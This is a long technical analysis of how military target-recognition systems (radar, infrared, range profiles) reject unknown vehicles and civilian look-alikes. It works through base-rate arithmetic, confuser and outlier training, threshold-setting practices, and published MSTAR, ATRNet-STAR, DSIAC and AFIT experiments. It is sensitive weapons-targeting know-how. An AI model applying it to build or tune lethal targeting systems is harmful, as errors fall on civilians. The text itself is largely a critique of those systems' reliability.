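Suppose an area holds 10 launchers and 990 civilian trucks. A system correctly identifies 90 percent of the launchers and mistakes 5 percent of the trucks for launchers (its false known acceptance rate). On average, it will report 9 real launchers and 49.5 trucks as launchers, so only about 15 percent of its launcher reports will be correct.

With T targets, C civilian objects, a share d of targets that the system names correctly and a false known acceptance rate f, the share of correct reports is

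T × d / (T × d + C × f)

Half the reports are right when C × f equals T × d. Here, f would have to be 9 / 990, or about 0.9 percent. For nine reports in ten to be right, f must fall to about 0.1 percent. In the table, d stays at 90 percent and only the number of trucks changes.

| Trucks per 10 launchers | Wrong reports at f = 5% | Share of reports that are right | f needed for half to be right |
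|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 95% | 90% |
| 90 | 4.5 | 67% | 10% |
| 990 | 49.5 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 9,990 | 499.5 | 1.8% | 0.09% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of launchers and trucks will report the 95 percent in the top row. The AUROC also differs little between a system that accepts many trucks and one that accepts few. If the scores of launchers and trucks follow bell curves with the same spread, a system that identifies 90 percent of launchers and accepts 5 percent of trucks has an AUROC of about 98 percent. Accepting only 0.9 percent of trucks, while still identifying 90 percent of launchers, requires an AUROC of about 99.5 percent.

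A fuel truck that looks like a launcher in one image will probably look like one in a second image, so errors in the two images are probably not independent. If they were, taking a second image of each reported object would leave only 0.25 percent of trucks mistaken for launchers both times, and about three reports in four would be right.

### Leaving civilian vehicles out of training

The easiest approach is to train only on targets and leave tractors, buses and trucks to novelty rejection. It needs no civilian data, so it treats no civilian type differently just because the developer happened to photograph it. It works if civilian vehicles lack the targets' features, which is doubtful for fuel trucks.

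A classifier can fail to reject even objects very unlike its targets. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained classifiers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory on seven MSTAR types, with 25 images of each. The classifier's confidence score separated these types from handwritten digits with an AUROC of only 22 percent, which means it was usually more confident about a digit than about a vehicle in its library.

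### One "other" class

Developers can instead use civilian images to train one extra "other" class, although it will cover only what they put into it.

Suppose a system measures only length. Launchers average 12 metres, fuel trucks 11 and cars 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the training set has as many launchers as civilian vehicles. An ordinary fuel truck, 11 metres long, then gets these probabilities of being a launcher:

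| Civilian vehicles in training | Probability of "launcher" |
|---|---|
| Cars only, as "other" | almost 1 |
| Cars and fuel trucks in equal numbers, as one bell curve called "other" | 0.57 |
| Cars and fuel trucks, as two separate types | 0.21 |

When cars are the only civilian vehicles in the training data, the system learns that civilian vehicles are short. The single bell curve does better, but it is centred at 8 metres, where there are no vehicles, and gives too little probability to the lengths where fuel trucks are common. A neural network can learn that "other" covers two separate groups, so the bell curve's fault mainly affects systems that use one template or one distribution per class. The fault in the first row affects every kind of system.

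Civilian images usually outnumber target images, and developers often correct for this. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) weights each class by the inverse of its size. With 1,000 launchers, 1,000 tanks and 8,000 civilian vehicles, each launcher image gets a weight of 3.33 and each civilian image 0.42. This keeps the civilian class from dominating training, but it also trains the network as if launchers and civilian vehicles were equally common. On a road with 99 trucks for every launcher, the network's launcher probabilities will be far too high unless the developer corrects them.

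The extra class is also hard to add later. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease photographs, reports that adding a class to a network already trained for the task disrupts the features it has learned, so the experimenters started again from a general pretrained network. They regard the extra class as roughly the best one can do when the unknown objects are identified and labelled beforehand, an assumption they call "operationally demanding".

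### Many civilian types as known negatives

A known negative is a non-target type that the developer has examples of and trains the system to reject. A developer can model types such as fuel trucks, buses and cranes as separate classes instead of grouping them into one "other" class.

Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, used MSTAR to test confuser models, which represent non-target objects the way target models represent targets. A plain system compares an image with a model of the target and declares a target if the match is close enough. Their system compared each image with the confuser models as well. For example, suppose an image differs from the launcher model by 0.20, within a limit of 0.25. The plain system reports a launcher, but the system with confuser models can reject the image if it differs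 from a fuel truck model by only 0.08.

They also modelled how match scores are distributed among targets and among confusers, so that a score can be converted into a probability. If targets and confusers are equally numerous and a given score is three times as common among confusers, an object with that score has a 0.25 probability of being a target.

The confuser models raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94. The more important test used confusers for which the system had no model. With the threshold set to accept 10 percent of these, the two kinds of model together raised the share of targets detected from 40 to 65 percent. With the threshold set to detect 90 percent of targets, they cut the share of confusers accepted from 50 to 35 percent. So models of some confusers also helped against confusers that had not been modeled. The error rate is still high for a road full of trucks, where accepting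 35 percent would mean reporting 9 launchers and about 347 trucks. However, the test objects were not a sample of civilian traffic, and the matching method was simple by current standards.

The models also made the system's confidence more accurate, cutting its typical error from 0.27 to 0.09. This accuracy depends on the assumed share of confusers. In the length example, if civilian vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1 and half of them are fuel trucks, an object 12 metres long has a 13 percent chance of being a launcher. A system that used these proportions and required 90 percent confidence would correctly not identify an average launcher, because length alone does not provide enough evidence.

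### Training the network to be unsure

Civilian images can also improve training without having a class of their own. In outlier exposure, the developer trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the target types whenever it gets an outlier, an image from outside the library. With two target types, the penalty on an outlier is

−½ ln p₁ − ½ ln p₂

During training, a truck that the network classifies as a T-72 with a probability of 0.95 adds a penalty of 1.52, while one that gets 0.5 for each of the two target types adds the minimum, 0.69. This pushes the network towards low confidence on trucks, so a threshold on the confidence score can then reject them. Bisgin and colleagues found that this training improved almost all the rejection methods they applied afterwards.

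Inkawhich used about 100,000 radar images as outliers. Some 90 percent showed ships, and none showed MSTAR vehicles. In each of 250 runs, seven randomly chosen MSTAR types formed the library and the other three served as unknown types. These are the AUROC results with 25 training images per type:

| Unknown images | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The other three MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
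| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68.3% | 97.3% |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 52.5% | 87.2% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |

The gain is very large for dissimilar objects but only about two points for the other MSTAR types. Civilian vehicles probably fall somewhere between. The results on simulated vehicles look encouraging, but *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulated radar images differ from real ones in background, reflections and noise, so the classifier may partly have detected that the images were simulated. Only random noise reached the 99.5 percent required for the road with 990 trucks.

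Outlier exposure may make a system worse at recognising known types in new conditions. When Li and colleagues used it to train a network on CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy on altered versions of known classes fell by more than 10 percent. Inkawhich found a loss of only about one point when the radar's viewing angle changed from 17 to 30 degrees. The loss may have been smaller because Inkawhich kept the feature network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it.

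In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) add a penalty on the overall strength of the features. A target with a strength below 50 adds the square of the shortfall times a constant, so a strength of 30 adds (50 − 30)² = 400 times the constant. A confuser adds the square of its strength, which pushes that strength towards zero. The system then rejects objects with weak features. They used ten target types, three confuser types for training, and further confuser types that appeared only in the test.

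Averaging 25 networks gave an AUROC of 0.95, and the networks named 92 percent of targets correctly without rejection. With rejection and confusers included, overall accuracy was 74 percent, mainly because the system labelled many confusers as one of two target types. Flynn and colleagues do not report separate figures for the confuser types used in training and the new ones.

They also set the threshold where the share of confusers rejected minus the share of targets wrongly rejected is greatest. This rule ignores how common targets and confusers are. Suppose one threshold keeps 95 percent of launchers and accepts 8 percent of trucks, while a stricter one keeps 80 percent and accepts 1 percent. The looser threshold is chosen under this rule, since 95 − 8 is more than 80 − 1. Among 10 launchers and 990 trucks, the looser threshold gives 9.5 correct launcher reports and about 79 false ones,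 while the stricter one gives 8 correct and about 10 false.

### Civilian types missing from training

A system that rejects every civilian type in its training set may still accept other civilian types as targets. Bisgin and colleagues divided photographs into known classes, negative classes that the network learned to reject, and unknown classes that appeared only in the test. Most methods worked well on new images of the negative classes but tended to do poorly on the unknown classes. Whatever separates targets from negatives in training may not separate targets from anything else, as with one-versus-all classifiers. According to *GAFD-CC* (2025), training with outliers can also bias a model towards those kinds of outlier.

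In the example with lengths, a system trained on launchers and fuel trucks would also reject cars, because cars are even shorter than fuel trucks. But it would give a 14-metre lorry a launcher probability above 0.999, because everything it learned to reject was shorter than a launcher. This suggests collecting look-alikes first, since they are the most useful negatives, but they have to surround the target in feature space. With hundreds of features, nobody can check that they do, so a system with known negatives still needs a novelty test, such as a limit on distance.

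A few truck types missing from the training set can cause most of the errors. Suppose 90 percent of the 990 trucks in an area belong to types in the training set, and the system wrongly reports 0.5 percent of these as targets and 20 percent of the rest. It then wrongly reports about 4 familiar trucks and 20 unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests only on familiar types would expect about 5 wrong reports. For half the reports to be right, unfamiliar types could make up no more than about 2 percent of the trucks.

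Developers can estimate the danger by testing on civilian types left out of training, as Flynn and colleagues did with their extra confusers. The estimate depends on which types are left out. Leaving out one of two similar vans makes the system look safer than leaving out all the fuel trucks does.

### What civilian images exist

Liu and colleagues, who built ATRNet-STAR at China's National University of Defense Technology, describe it as the largest public collection of vehicle radar images. It covers 40 civilian types, made up of 13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special-purpose vehicles. A drone-mounted radar imaged them in two frequency bands at a resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres. All 40 types appear in a city, at a factory and on sandstone, but only 11 appear in woodland and on bare soil. Shaya points out that the published total of 194,324 images counts each image twice,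 because the collection stores it in two coordinate systems. Older civilian collections are smaller, with real radar data on 13 types in Gotcha and simulated data on 10 in CV Domes.

ATRNet-STAR contains no military vehicles, so a developer needs another source of targets. *SAR-GTR* (2025) describes a 50-type test that adds the ten MSTAR vehicles. A similar mixture would be risky for training a system to reject civilian trucks, because the two collections differ in more than their vehicles. MSTAR images have a resolution of 30 centimetres and mostly show vehicles on grass.

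Shaya's experiments show how much a network can learn from such differences. With the vehicle blanked out of every image, a network still identified the correct type among the 40 in ATRNet-STAR 63 percent of the time. On MSTAR, a network reached 73 percent accuracy from a narrow frame of background. A network trained on MSTAR targets and ATRNet-STAR negatives could therefore separate the two groups almost perfectly without using the vehicles, then fail when a civilian truck drives across grass. Imaging targets and civilian vehicles with the same radar in the same places would avoid this.

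For optical sensors, ordinary photographs of civilian vehicles are easy to find, and Liu and colleagues note that overhead collections in visible light and infrared have also grown. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how developers of self-driving cars cut objects out of the general photograph collections COCO and ADE20K and paste them into road scenes as outliers. A military developer could likewise paste civilian trucks into drone footage, though the network might learn to spot the pasted edges. The survey found little research on how the choice of outliers affects the result.

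## How rejection of unknown types has been tested on military sensor data

Civilian images let a developer test a system on trucks, but a fielded system will also meet vehicles that appear in no collection. Experimenters imitate this by hiding some of the types they have. Most tests follow the same steps:

1. Divide the available types into a library and a group of held-out types, which stand in for unknown types.
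2. Train the classifier on the library types, sometimes with a few known negatives.
3. Choose a novelty score and set a threshold on it.
4. Run new images of both groups through the system. Count the share of held-out vehicles that get a library label (the false known acceptance rate) and the share of library vehicles that the system refuses (the loss of known types).
5. Repeat with other types held out.

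Step 4 needs both counts, because a system that refuses everything has a false known acceptance rate of zero.

### What the tester knows about the unknowns

The value of the result depends heavily on how the tester sets the threshold. In a transparent setting, the tester picks the threshold that works best on the test images, knowing which of them show unknown types. In a semi-blind setting, the tester sets the threshold without the test images but knows something about the unknown types in them, for instance from other images of the same types. In a blind setting, the tester knows nothing about those types and uses only library images, perhaps with known negatives of other types.

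Suppose novelty scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for library vehicles, 3 for bulldozers and 1 for a tank outside the library. A blind tester sets the threshold at 1.645 to reject 5 percent of library vehicles. A transparent tester picks the threshold that gives the fewest errors on equal numbers of library vehicles and one unknown type, which is midway between their mean scores.

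| How the tester sets the threshold | Threshold | Library vehicles refused | Bulldozers accepted | Other tanks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, from library images | 1.645 | 5% | 9% | 74% |
| Transparent, with bulldozers in the test | 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 69% |
| Transparent, with other tanks in the test | 0.5 | 31% | 1% | 31% |

In a transparent test on the other tanks, the tester would choose a threshold of 0.5 and the system would accept 31 percent of them. A developer who has no images of those tanks has no reason to choose 0.5, and the fielded system would accept 69 or 74 percent. A semi-blind tester with a few dozen separate images of the same tanks would also choose a threshold near 0.5. Only a blind test limits the tester to what a developer knows before deployment, so only blind results can estimate how many unknown vehicles a fielded system would accept. The AUROC cannot provide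 this estimate because it does not depend on any one threshold.

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, write that developers generally tune the rejection threshold on a few test samples, and that this threshold becomes less accurate as the system encounters more new types.

### Confusers and clutter, 2004 to 2007

Radar engineers were testing rejection on MSTAR before deep networks became common. In *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004) built a system to identify MSTAR vehicles, including variants, and reject confusers and clutter images. Its features, taken from each image's Fourier transform, did not change when the vehicle was off-centre. They added two new confusers to the two standard ones used in earlier work. They describe their test with eight target types and two confusers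 as the first of its size.

Patnaik and Casasent (2007), in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, used filters, templates that the system slides over the image to find a strong match. They kept all confuser and clutter images out of the training and validation data, so their design was blind in the sense above.

They also did not assume, as most earlier experimenters had, that the system knew which way the vehicle was facing. This makes rejection harder because an unknown vehicle has more filters it could match by chance. If a bulldozer had an independent 2 percent chance of matching each filter, it would match at least one of 30 filters 45 percent of the time.

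### Infrared and visible images, 2022

In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, Safaei and colleagues (2022) tested deep networks on DSIAC, a collection of visible-light and infrared vehicle images. They call their work the first to consider open-set recognition for target recognition systems, but that is hard to accept given the earlier MSTAR confuser tests. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also lists several open-set studies on radar images, including one on MSTAR by Scherreik and colleagues.

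DSIAC has eight types: six military vehicles, a pickup and a sport vehicle. Safaei and colleagues put five randomly chosen types in the library and held out the other three. They used three such random splits and ran the experiment three times on each.

Their method gives each library type its own yes-or-no output, like the one-versus-all classifiers described earlier. An ordinary classifier picks the closest type, and the system accepts that label only if the type's output exceeds 0.9. With five types, training every output on every image would give each output about four negative examples for every positive one and bias it toward no. Each image therefore trains only two outputs, the one for its true type and the one for the wrong type it most resembles.

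The table gives the average AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Images | Softmax | OpenMax | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, 1,000 m | 94.3 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 0.6 | 96.3 ± 1.1 |
| Infrared, 3,000 m | 86.1 ± 7.1 | 87.0 ± 6.2 | 87.5 ± 8.6 |
| Infrared, three distances together | 92.0 ± 1.2 | 90.8 ± 1.2 | 92.9 ± 2.3 |
| Visible, three distances together | 94.7 ± 0.9 | 93.9 ± 1.8 | 94.9 ± 1.4 |

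Distance affects the results more than the choice of method does. At 3,000 metres the vehicle covers fewer pixels, all three methods lose about seven to nine points, and the results vary widely. Safaei and colleagues' method leads softmax by 0.9 points in infrared and 0.2 in visible light, less than the standard deviations, although they say it beats softmax and OpenMax by a considerable margin on the combined images.

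The method has a larger lead in accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it gives the right library type or labels a held-out vehicle "unknown". On the combined infrared images it scored 86.4 percent, against 78.1 for softmax and 81.4 for OpenMax. Since the AUROCs are so close, part of this lead may come from the thresholds. Safaei and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.9.

The accuracy figure also does not show the false known acceptance rate. If every type had the same number of test images, 86.4 percent could mean that the system named every library vehicle correctly but accepted 36 percent of the unknown ones, or that it rejected every unknown vehicle but got 22 percent of the library vehicles wrong.

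### Five choices of unknown types on MSTAR

Lee and Kim's experiment is more informative, because they report both kinds of error and vary which types they hold out. They trained a small network on a quarter of the usual MSTAR training images. They set the threshold for each library type at the largest novelty score among that type's training images, without using any unknown types. The system classified an object as unknown only if its score exceeded the threshold for every library type.

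These results use the Mahalanobis distance between features. The BRDM-2 is an armoured scout car, the BTR-60 a wheeled troop carrier, the T-62 an older tank and the ZSU-23 a tracked anti-aircraft gun.

| Held-out types | AUROC | Library vehicles refused | Unknown vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.91 | 15% | 20% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.45 | 14% | 91% |
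| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.72 | 10% | 60% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.46 | 0% | 99% |
| All except 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 0.92 | 1% | 78% |

The first two rows use the same ten types, but the second swaps the library and unknown types, and the AUROC drops from 0.91 to slightly below chance. Someone who tested only the first split would have concluded that the method works.

The first and last rows have nearly the same AUROC, but the system accepted 20 percent of the unknown vehicles in the first and 78 percent in the last. A good threshold may well have existed in the last case, but the blind rule did not select it.

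The amount of training data can also make the threshold unreliable. Lee and Kim held out the types in the first row and varied the share of the training images they used from 5 to 100 percent. With all the images, the AUROC was 0.93, but the system accepted 91 percent of the unknown vehicles. With a tenth of the images, the AUROC was still 0.85, but the system rejected 98 percent of the library vehicles.

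A likely reason is that one odd training image can set the threshold. The largest score also tends to rise with the number of images. With few images, the means and covariances fit the training vehicles so closely that any new image looks far away. A threshold set on held-out library images would have allowed for this.

Lee and Kim's remedy is to compare images in pairs. They shift and scale each image's list of features so that its average is 0 and its variance 1, and then subtract a stored image's list from the new one. The variance of the difference is

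2 × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two lists. A T-72 that correlates at 0.9 with stored T-72s gives a variance of 0.2, while a bulldozer that correlates at 0.3 gives 1.4.

Using these differences instead of the raw features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.46 to 0.87 in the fourth division and from 0.45 to 0.63 in the second, but lowered it slightly in the first. In the fourth division, the blind threshold still accepted 98 percent of the unknown vehicles. OpenMax with the differences gave steadier results, accepting between 17 and 46 percent of the unknown vehicles and rejecting between 4 and 33 percent of the library vehicles across the five divisions.

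Lee and Kim's test set may include training images by mistake. It has 3,502 images, 299 more than the standard MSTAR test set of 3,203, and 299 is also the number of 2S1 training images. They list 573 test images of the 2S1. If the training images were included, the figures for divisions with the 2S1 in the library are somewhat too favourable.

### Training on simulated radar images

Measured radar images are expensive, so developers would like to train on simulated ones, made by tracing radar rays as they bounce off a 3D model of the vehicle. Flynn and colleagues, whose feature-strength method appeared earlier, varied how many measured images they added to their simulated training set and tested only on measured images.

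| Measured images in training | Networks | AUROC | Targets named correctly, without rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43% |
| 0 | 25, averaged | 0.797 | 35% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86% |
| 250 | 25, averaged | 0.952 | 92% |

The 250 measured images, about 19 for each of the ten targets and three training confusers, doubled the share of targets named correctly and raised the AUROC by nine points. A network trained only on simulated T-72s probably responds weakly to a real one, which makes the real tank harder to tell from a confuser.

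In Flynn and colleagues' results, averaging networks lowered the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.797 when there were no measured images, although they write that it improved the AUROC for every number of measured images. Averaging removes errors that differ from one network to the next, so it cannot correct the networks if all 25 learned the same wrong features from the same simulator.

They also fed the outputs of all 25 networks into a small additional network that learned how much weight to give each. With 250 measured images, this raised overall accuracy, counting confusers as a separate class, from 74 to 76 percent. The AUROC stayed at 0.95.

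These accuracies probably overstate performance in the field. Flynn and colleagues apparently applied their threshold rule, described in the previous section, to the test images themselves. If so, the setting was transparent.

### Range profiles and drones, 2026

Some radars record a range profile instead of an image. It gives the strength of the echo at each distance along the line of sight, so an aircraft appears as a row of peaks. In *JointHRRP-Net*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated profiles of 12 aircraft types under one to four kinds of jamming at once. Their network separates the aircraft's echo from the jamming, then identifies its type. For the open-set test, they put nine types in the library, held out the other three and applied OpenMax with a threshold of 0.5.

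The system accepted 99.75 percent of the library aircraft and named 96.3 percent of them correctly. Its AUROC for separating known from unknown aircraft was 0.905. These figures suggest that it let most unknown aircraft through. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.905 would put their averages 1.86 standard deviations apart, and a threshold loose enough to accept 99.75 percent of the library aircraft would also accept about 83 percent of the unknown ones. This is a rough estimate, since real OpenMax scores may not follow bell curves. The test also used only one split of the 12 types into known and unknown, and all 12 were simulated. Turnbaugh's experiment, covered in a later section, used range profiles from a real radar.

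For drones, the results were near or below chance. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan simulated how 5G phone signals reflect from birds and five kinds of drone, and held out one, two or three of the drones. They trained their classifier on extra artificial signals that obeyed the physics of rotors. With only the racing drone held out, the AUROC was 0.245, so the system usually scored the unknown drone as more familiar than the known classes. The AUROC was 0.489 with two drones held out and 0.564 with three. In another experiment, the same method gave 0.557 with the same two drones held out, which suggests that results can vary noticeably between runs.

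Kulhandjian and Aslanyan emphasise a different measure, the adjusted Rand index, which shows how well the system groups unknown drones by type. A perfect grouping scores 1 and a random one about 0. Their method scored 0.92 with two unknown types. Grouping unknown drones is useful only after the system has recognised them as unknown, and an AUROC near 0.5 means it mostly has not. They attribute the low AUROC to a tighter boundary around the known drones, but moving a threshold does not change the AUROC.

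### Few held-out types, wide uncertainty

These experiments held out between one and seven types. Each type may have hundreds of images, but more images of the D7 only make the estimate for the D7 more precise. Predicting how a system will treat a new vehicle type requires an estimate of how much the false known acceptance rate varies between types, and only holding out more types improves that estimate.

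Suppose a system accepts 10 percent of one held-out type and 50 percent of another. The average is 30 percent and the standard deviation s between types is 28 points. The usual 95 percent interval for the average over n types is

average ± t × s / √n

where t comes from a standard table and is large when n is small. For two types, t is 12.7 and the interval is 30 ± 254 points, so the data rule out nothing between 0 and 100 percent. For 20 types with the same average and spread, t is 2.09 and the interval is 30 ± 13 points, or 17 to 43 percent.

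A perfect result is also weak evidence if few types were tested. A system that reliably rejects both of two held-out types could still fail on up to 78 percent of all unknown types, at 95 percent confidence. If it reliably rejects all of 20 held-out types, the limit is 14 percent.

Both calculations assume that the held-out types are a random sample of what the system will meet. The MSTAR types are mostly Soviet-designed military vehicles, so tests on them give little evidence about buses or Western tanks. Repeating the test with different types held out does not enlarge the sample, because all 120 ways to hold out three of MSTAR's ten types reuse the same ten. Repetition can still reveal that a result depends on one lucky choice of held-out types, as Lee and Kim's table shows.

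### The vehicle or the ground under it

The images in these tests also contain the ground around the vehicle. Shaya's network reached 73.3 percent accuracy on MSTAR with the vehicle masked out, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The mask covered 96 by 96 pixels of a 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. A smaller mask of 64 by 64 pixels gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9 percent, so the information is not just in the ground closest to the vehicle. With only the vehicle visible, accuracy was 98.5 percent.

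Radar researchers have known since at least 2004 that shared backgrounds can inflate scores, when Schumacher and a colleague showed that several recognition methods scored well because the MSTAR training and test images share the same clutter. Newer networks have the same problem. One that trained on about 180,000 radar images before learning the MSTAR types scored 79.2 percent on the background alone.

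The background stops helping a network recognize vehicles when the scene changes. Using the 40 civilian types in ATRNet-STAR, Shaya trained a network on sandstone and bare-soil scenes and tested it on city, factory and woodland scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8 percent on the training scenes to 22.8 percent on the new ones. With everything but the vehicle masked, accuracy on the new scenes was 30.8 percent, so the background there had been lowering accuracy.

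Shaya's networks had to name a library type every time, so the results do not measure rejection, but it is reasonable to infer that background also affects the rejection of unknown types. If the ground in the D7 images differs from the ground in the library images, a novelty test may reject an image because of its ground and be scored as if it had detected the bulldozer. Ground that looks the same in all the images could instead make a held-out vehicle seem more familiar. The low AUROCs in Lee and Kim's second and fourth divisions show that any help from the background is not always enough to separate unknown types from known ones.

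Lee and Kim expect their subtraction to cancel the clutter that two images share. This works if library and unknown vehicles stand on similar ground. If each type stands on different ground, the subtraction cancels the clutter between two images of the same type but not between an unknown vehicle and the library, so the clutter would still help to identify the vehicle as unknown.

Two experiments would show whether a given system is relying on the ground around the vehicles to reject unknown types. In the first, the tester masks the vehicle in both library and held-out images and measures the AUROC for separating the two groups by what remains. A value well above 0.5 would mean that the ground alone separates them. In the second, the tester images the held-out vehicles on the same ground as the library vehicles and checks whether the false known acceptance rate rises. The second experiment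 is more expensive, but it is closer to the case of a bulldozer working where tanks usually park.

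## Giving the two refusals separate outputs

A system that withholds a label can also report why. An output of "T-72 or BMP-2" gives the operator a short list, and another radar pass or a different sensor may show which is correct. An output of "unknown" means that the operator has to look outside the library, for example by sending the image to an analyst.

Suppose a system refuses to label 100 vehicles, 60 because two library types fit about equally well and 40 because none fits. A second pass would identify 45 of the 60 and none of the 40. With a single "no label" output, the aircraft has to make a second pass over all 100 vehicles to identify those 45. With separate outputs, it makes 60 second passes to identify the same 45, and an analyst gets the images of the other 40 at once.

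One objection to separate outputs is that operators would have to interpret too many of them under time pressure. A library of 34 types, like the one Sandia demonstrated, allows 561 different pairs. A more serious objection is that the system can confuse the two refusals. If it reports "T-72 or BMP-2" for a tractor, it prompts the operator to choose between two wrong names, which a plain "no label" would not. If it reports "unknown" for a poor image of a BMP-2, the analyst searches outside the library for a vehicle that is in it.

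As an earlier section explained, one threshold on a combined score is enough to decide whether to give a label, so separate outputs are useful only if the operator would respond differently to them. If both refusals lead to the same action, such as holding fire and calling an analyst, the second output adds errors without any benefit.

### The AFIT combined classifier

Turnbaugh describes an early attempt at the US Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) to detect unknown types from the classifier's own probabilities. Albrecht added up the probabilities of every type except the most likely one and treated a large total as a sign of an unknown type. With two types in the library, the total is 0.43 for the poor BMP-2 image but only 0.05 for an unknown vehicle to which softmax gives 0.95 for the T-72. The rule would call the BMP-2 unknown and accept the other vehicle, because the total measures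 ambiguity.

Turnbaugh's combined classifier uses two parts with a threshold each:

1. The classifier measures the input's distance to every library type and picks the nearest.
2. It applies the margin rule described earlier to these distances, and withholds the label if the gap between the two nearest types is too small.
3. A detector with its own threshold decides whether the input belongs in the library at all. In the general design, it rejects the input if the distance to the nearest type is too large.
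4. If the detector rejects the input, the output is "out-of-library", whatever the classifier found. Otherwise the classifier's result stands, whether that is a type or a non-declaration.

The novelty detector takes precedence because every input, even a tractor, has two nearest types, and a short list of types is useful only if at least one of them fits. Turnbaugh's formula for the combined system omits the case in which both parts reject the input, but the accompanying text gives "out-of-library" priority over every other label, so that is the output.

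The running example needs a third type here. With only two, the gap between the distances equals the whole range, so it is never smaller than the required percentage of the range, and the margin rule never leads to a refusal. The table adds the BTR-70 and uses invented distances, a margin of 20 percent and a novelty threshold of 3.

| Object | Distance to T-72 | BMP-2 | BTR-70 | Classifier | Detector | Output |
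|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor image of a BMP-2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 5.0 | non-declaration | in library | non-declaration |
| Unseen version of the T-72 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 | T-72 | out of library | unknown |
| Decoy T-72 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 5.2 | T-72 | in library | T-72 |
| Civilian tractor | 7.0 | 7.1 | 8.0 | non-declaration | out of library | unknown |

Both parts refuse the tractor. If the non-declaration took precedence, the operator would learn only that it might be a T-72 or a BMP-2.

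The unseen T-72 shows the disadvantage of this order. The classifier found one type clearly nearer than the others, but the output omits this. If the label "T-72" is meant to cover every version, "unknown, nearest to T-72" would be more useful. The decoy passes both tests, so separating the refusals does not help catch it. An even worse image of the BMP-2, at a distance of 3.5 from both tracked vehicles, would be rejected as unknown although its type is in the library.

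### Two floors in one optimisation

Turnbaugh chooses the thresholds by solving an optimisation problem. In simplified form it is

maximise accuracy, subject to

- critical errors < Π₁
- non-critical errors < Π₂
- true positive rate > Π₃
- declaration rate > Π₄
- detection rate for unknown types > Π₅

Labeling a hostile vehicle as non-hostile, or the reverse, is a critical error, while confusing types within one of those groups is a non-critical error. Decision-makers choose the limits. The full problem also covers the choice of sensors, the number of looks at the target, and the cost and size of the equipment.

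One of Turnbaugh's experiments shows why the declaration rate needs a floor. It used ten library types and no unknown ones, and it maximised accuracy on the vehicles the system labelled, with no minimum declaration rate. Accuracy rose from 77 percent under a forced decision to 91 percent with the margin rule, but the system labelled only 58 percent of the vehicles. The selected margin, 3 percent of the range, was the largest allowed in the search, so a larger one might have scored higher still by refusing more vehicles.

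The minimum detection rate for unknown types is necessary for a different reason. Catching a tractor does not improve accuracy on library vehicles, so a search that maximises accuracy alone does not favour settings that catch unknown types.

The two floors conflict because both thresholds refuse some library vehicles. In the earlier one-measurement example, BMP-2s average −1 and T-72s average 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose an unknown type averages 4 with the same standard deviation. The system refuses measurements too close to 0 as ambiguous and measurements too far from 0 as novel. For each pair of floors, the table gives the best accuracy on labelled library vehicles.

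| Minimum declaration rate | Minimum detection of the unknown type | Library refused as novel | Library refused as ambiguous | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 4% | 36% | 93% |
| 80% | 90% | 4% | 16% | 88% |
| 60% | 99% | 25% | 15% | 85% |
| 80% | 99% | 25% | | no solution |

To catch 99 percent of the unknown type instead of 90 percent, the system must refuse 25 percent of library vehicles as novel. If it must also declare at least 60 percent of library vehicles, it can refuse only 15 percent as ambiguous, and accuracy falls by eight points. If it must declare at least 80 percent, no pair of thresholds meets both requirements. A developer can fill in this table only if they know that the unknown type averages 4.

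### What the AFIT experiment found

Turnbaugh tested the system on radar images collected at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and converted to range profiles. The library held five hostile types (a Scud launcher, a Smerch rocket launcher, a T-72, and the radar and launcher of the SA-6 air defence system) and five friendly or civilian ones, including a Humvee and several trucks. The five unknown types were a BMP-1, a BTR-70, an SA-13 and two vehicles of the SA-8 system.

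Leap, another AFIT researcher, had already tried to detect such vehicles by training a network to treat empty regions of the feature space as "out-of-library". This worked on simulated bell-shaped data but did poorly on the radar data. According to Turnbaugh, this is because the unknown types occupy the same regions as the library types, and few fall in the empty ones.

Turnbaugh therefore gave each library type its own detector. The T-72's detector only decides whether an object that the classifier has called a T-72 really is one. It is trained separately for each 15-degree sector of viewing angle, with T-72 images as positive examples and images of the other nine types as stand-ins for everything else. The training uses no unknown types, so it is blind in the sense used earlier, and it relies on the same assumption as the one-versus-all classifiers.

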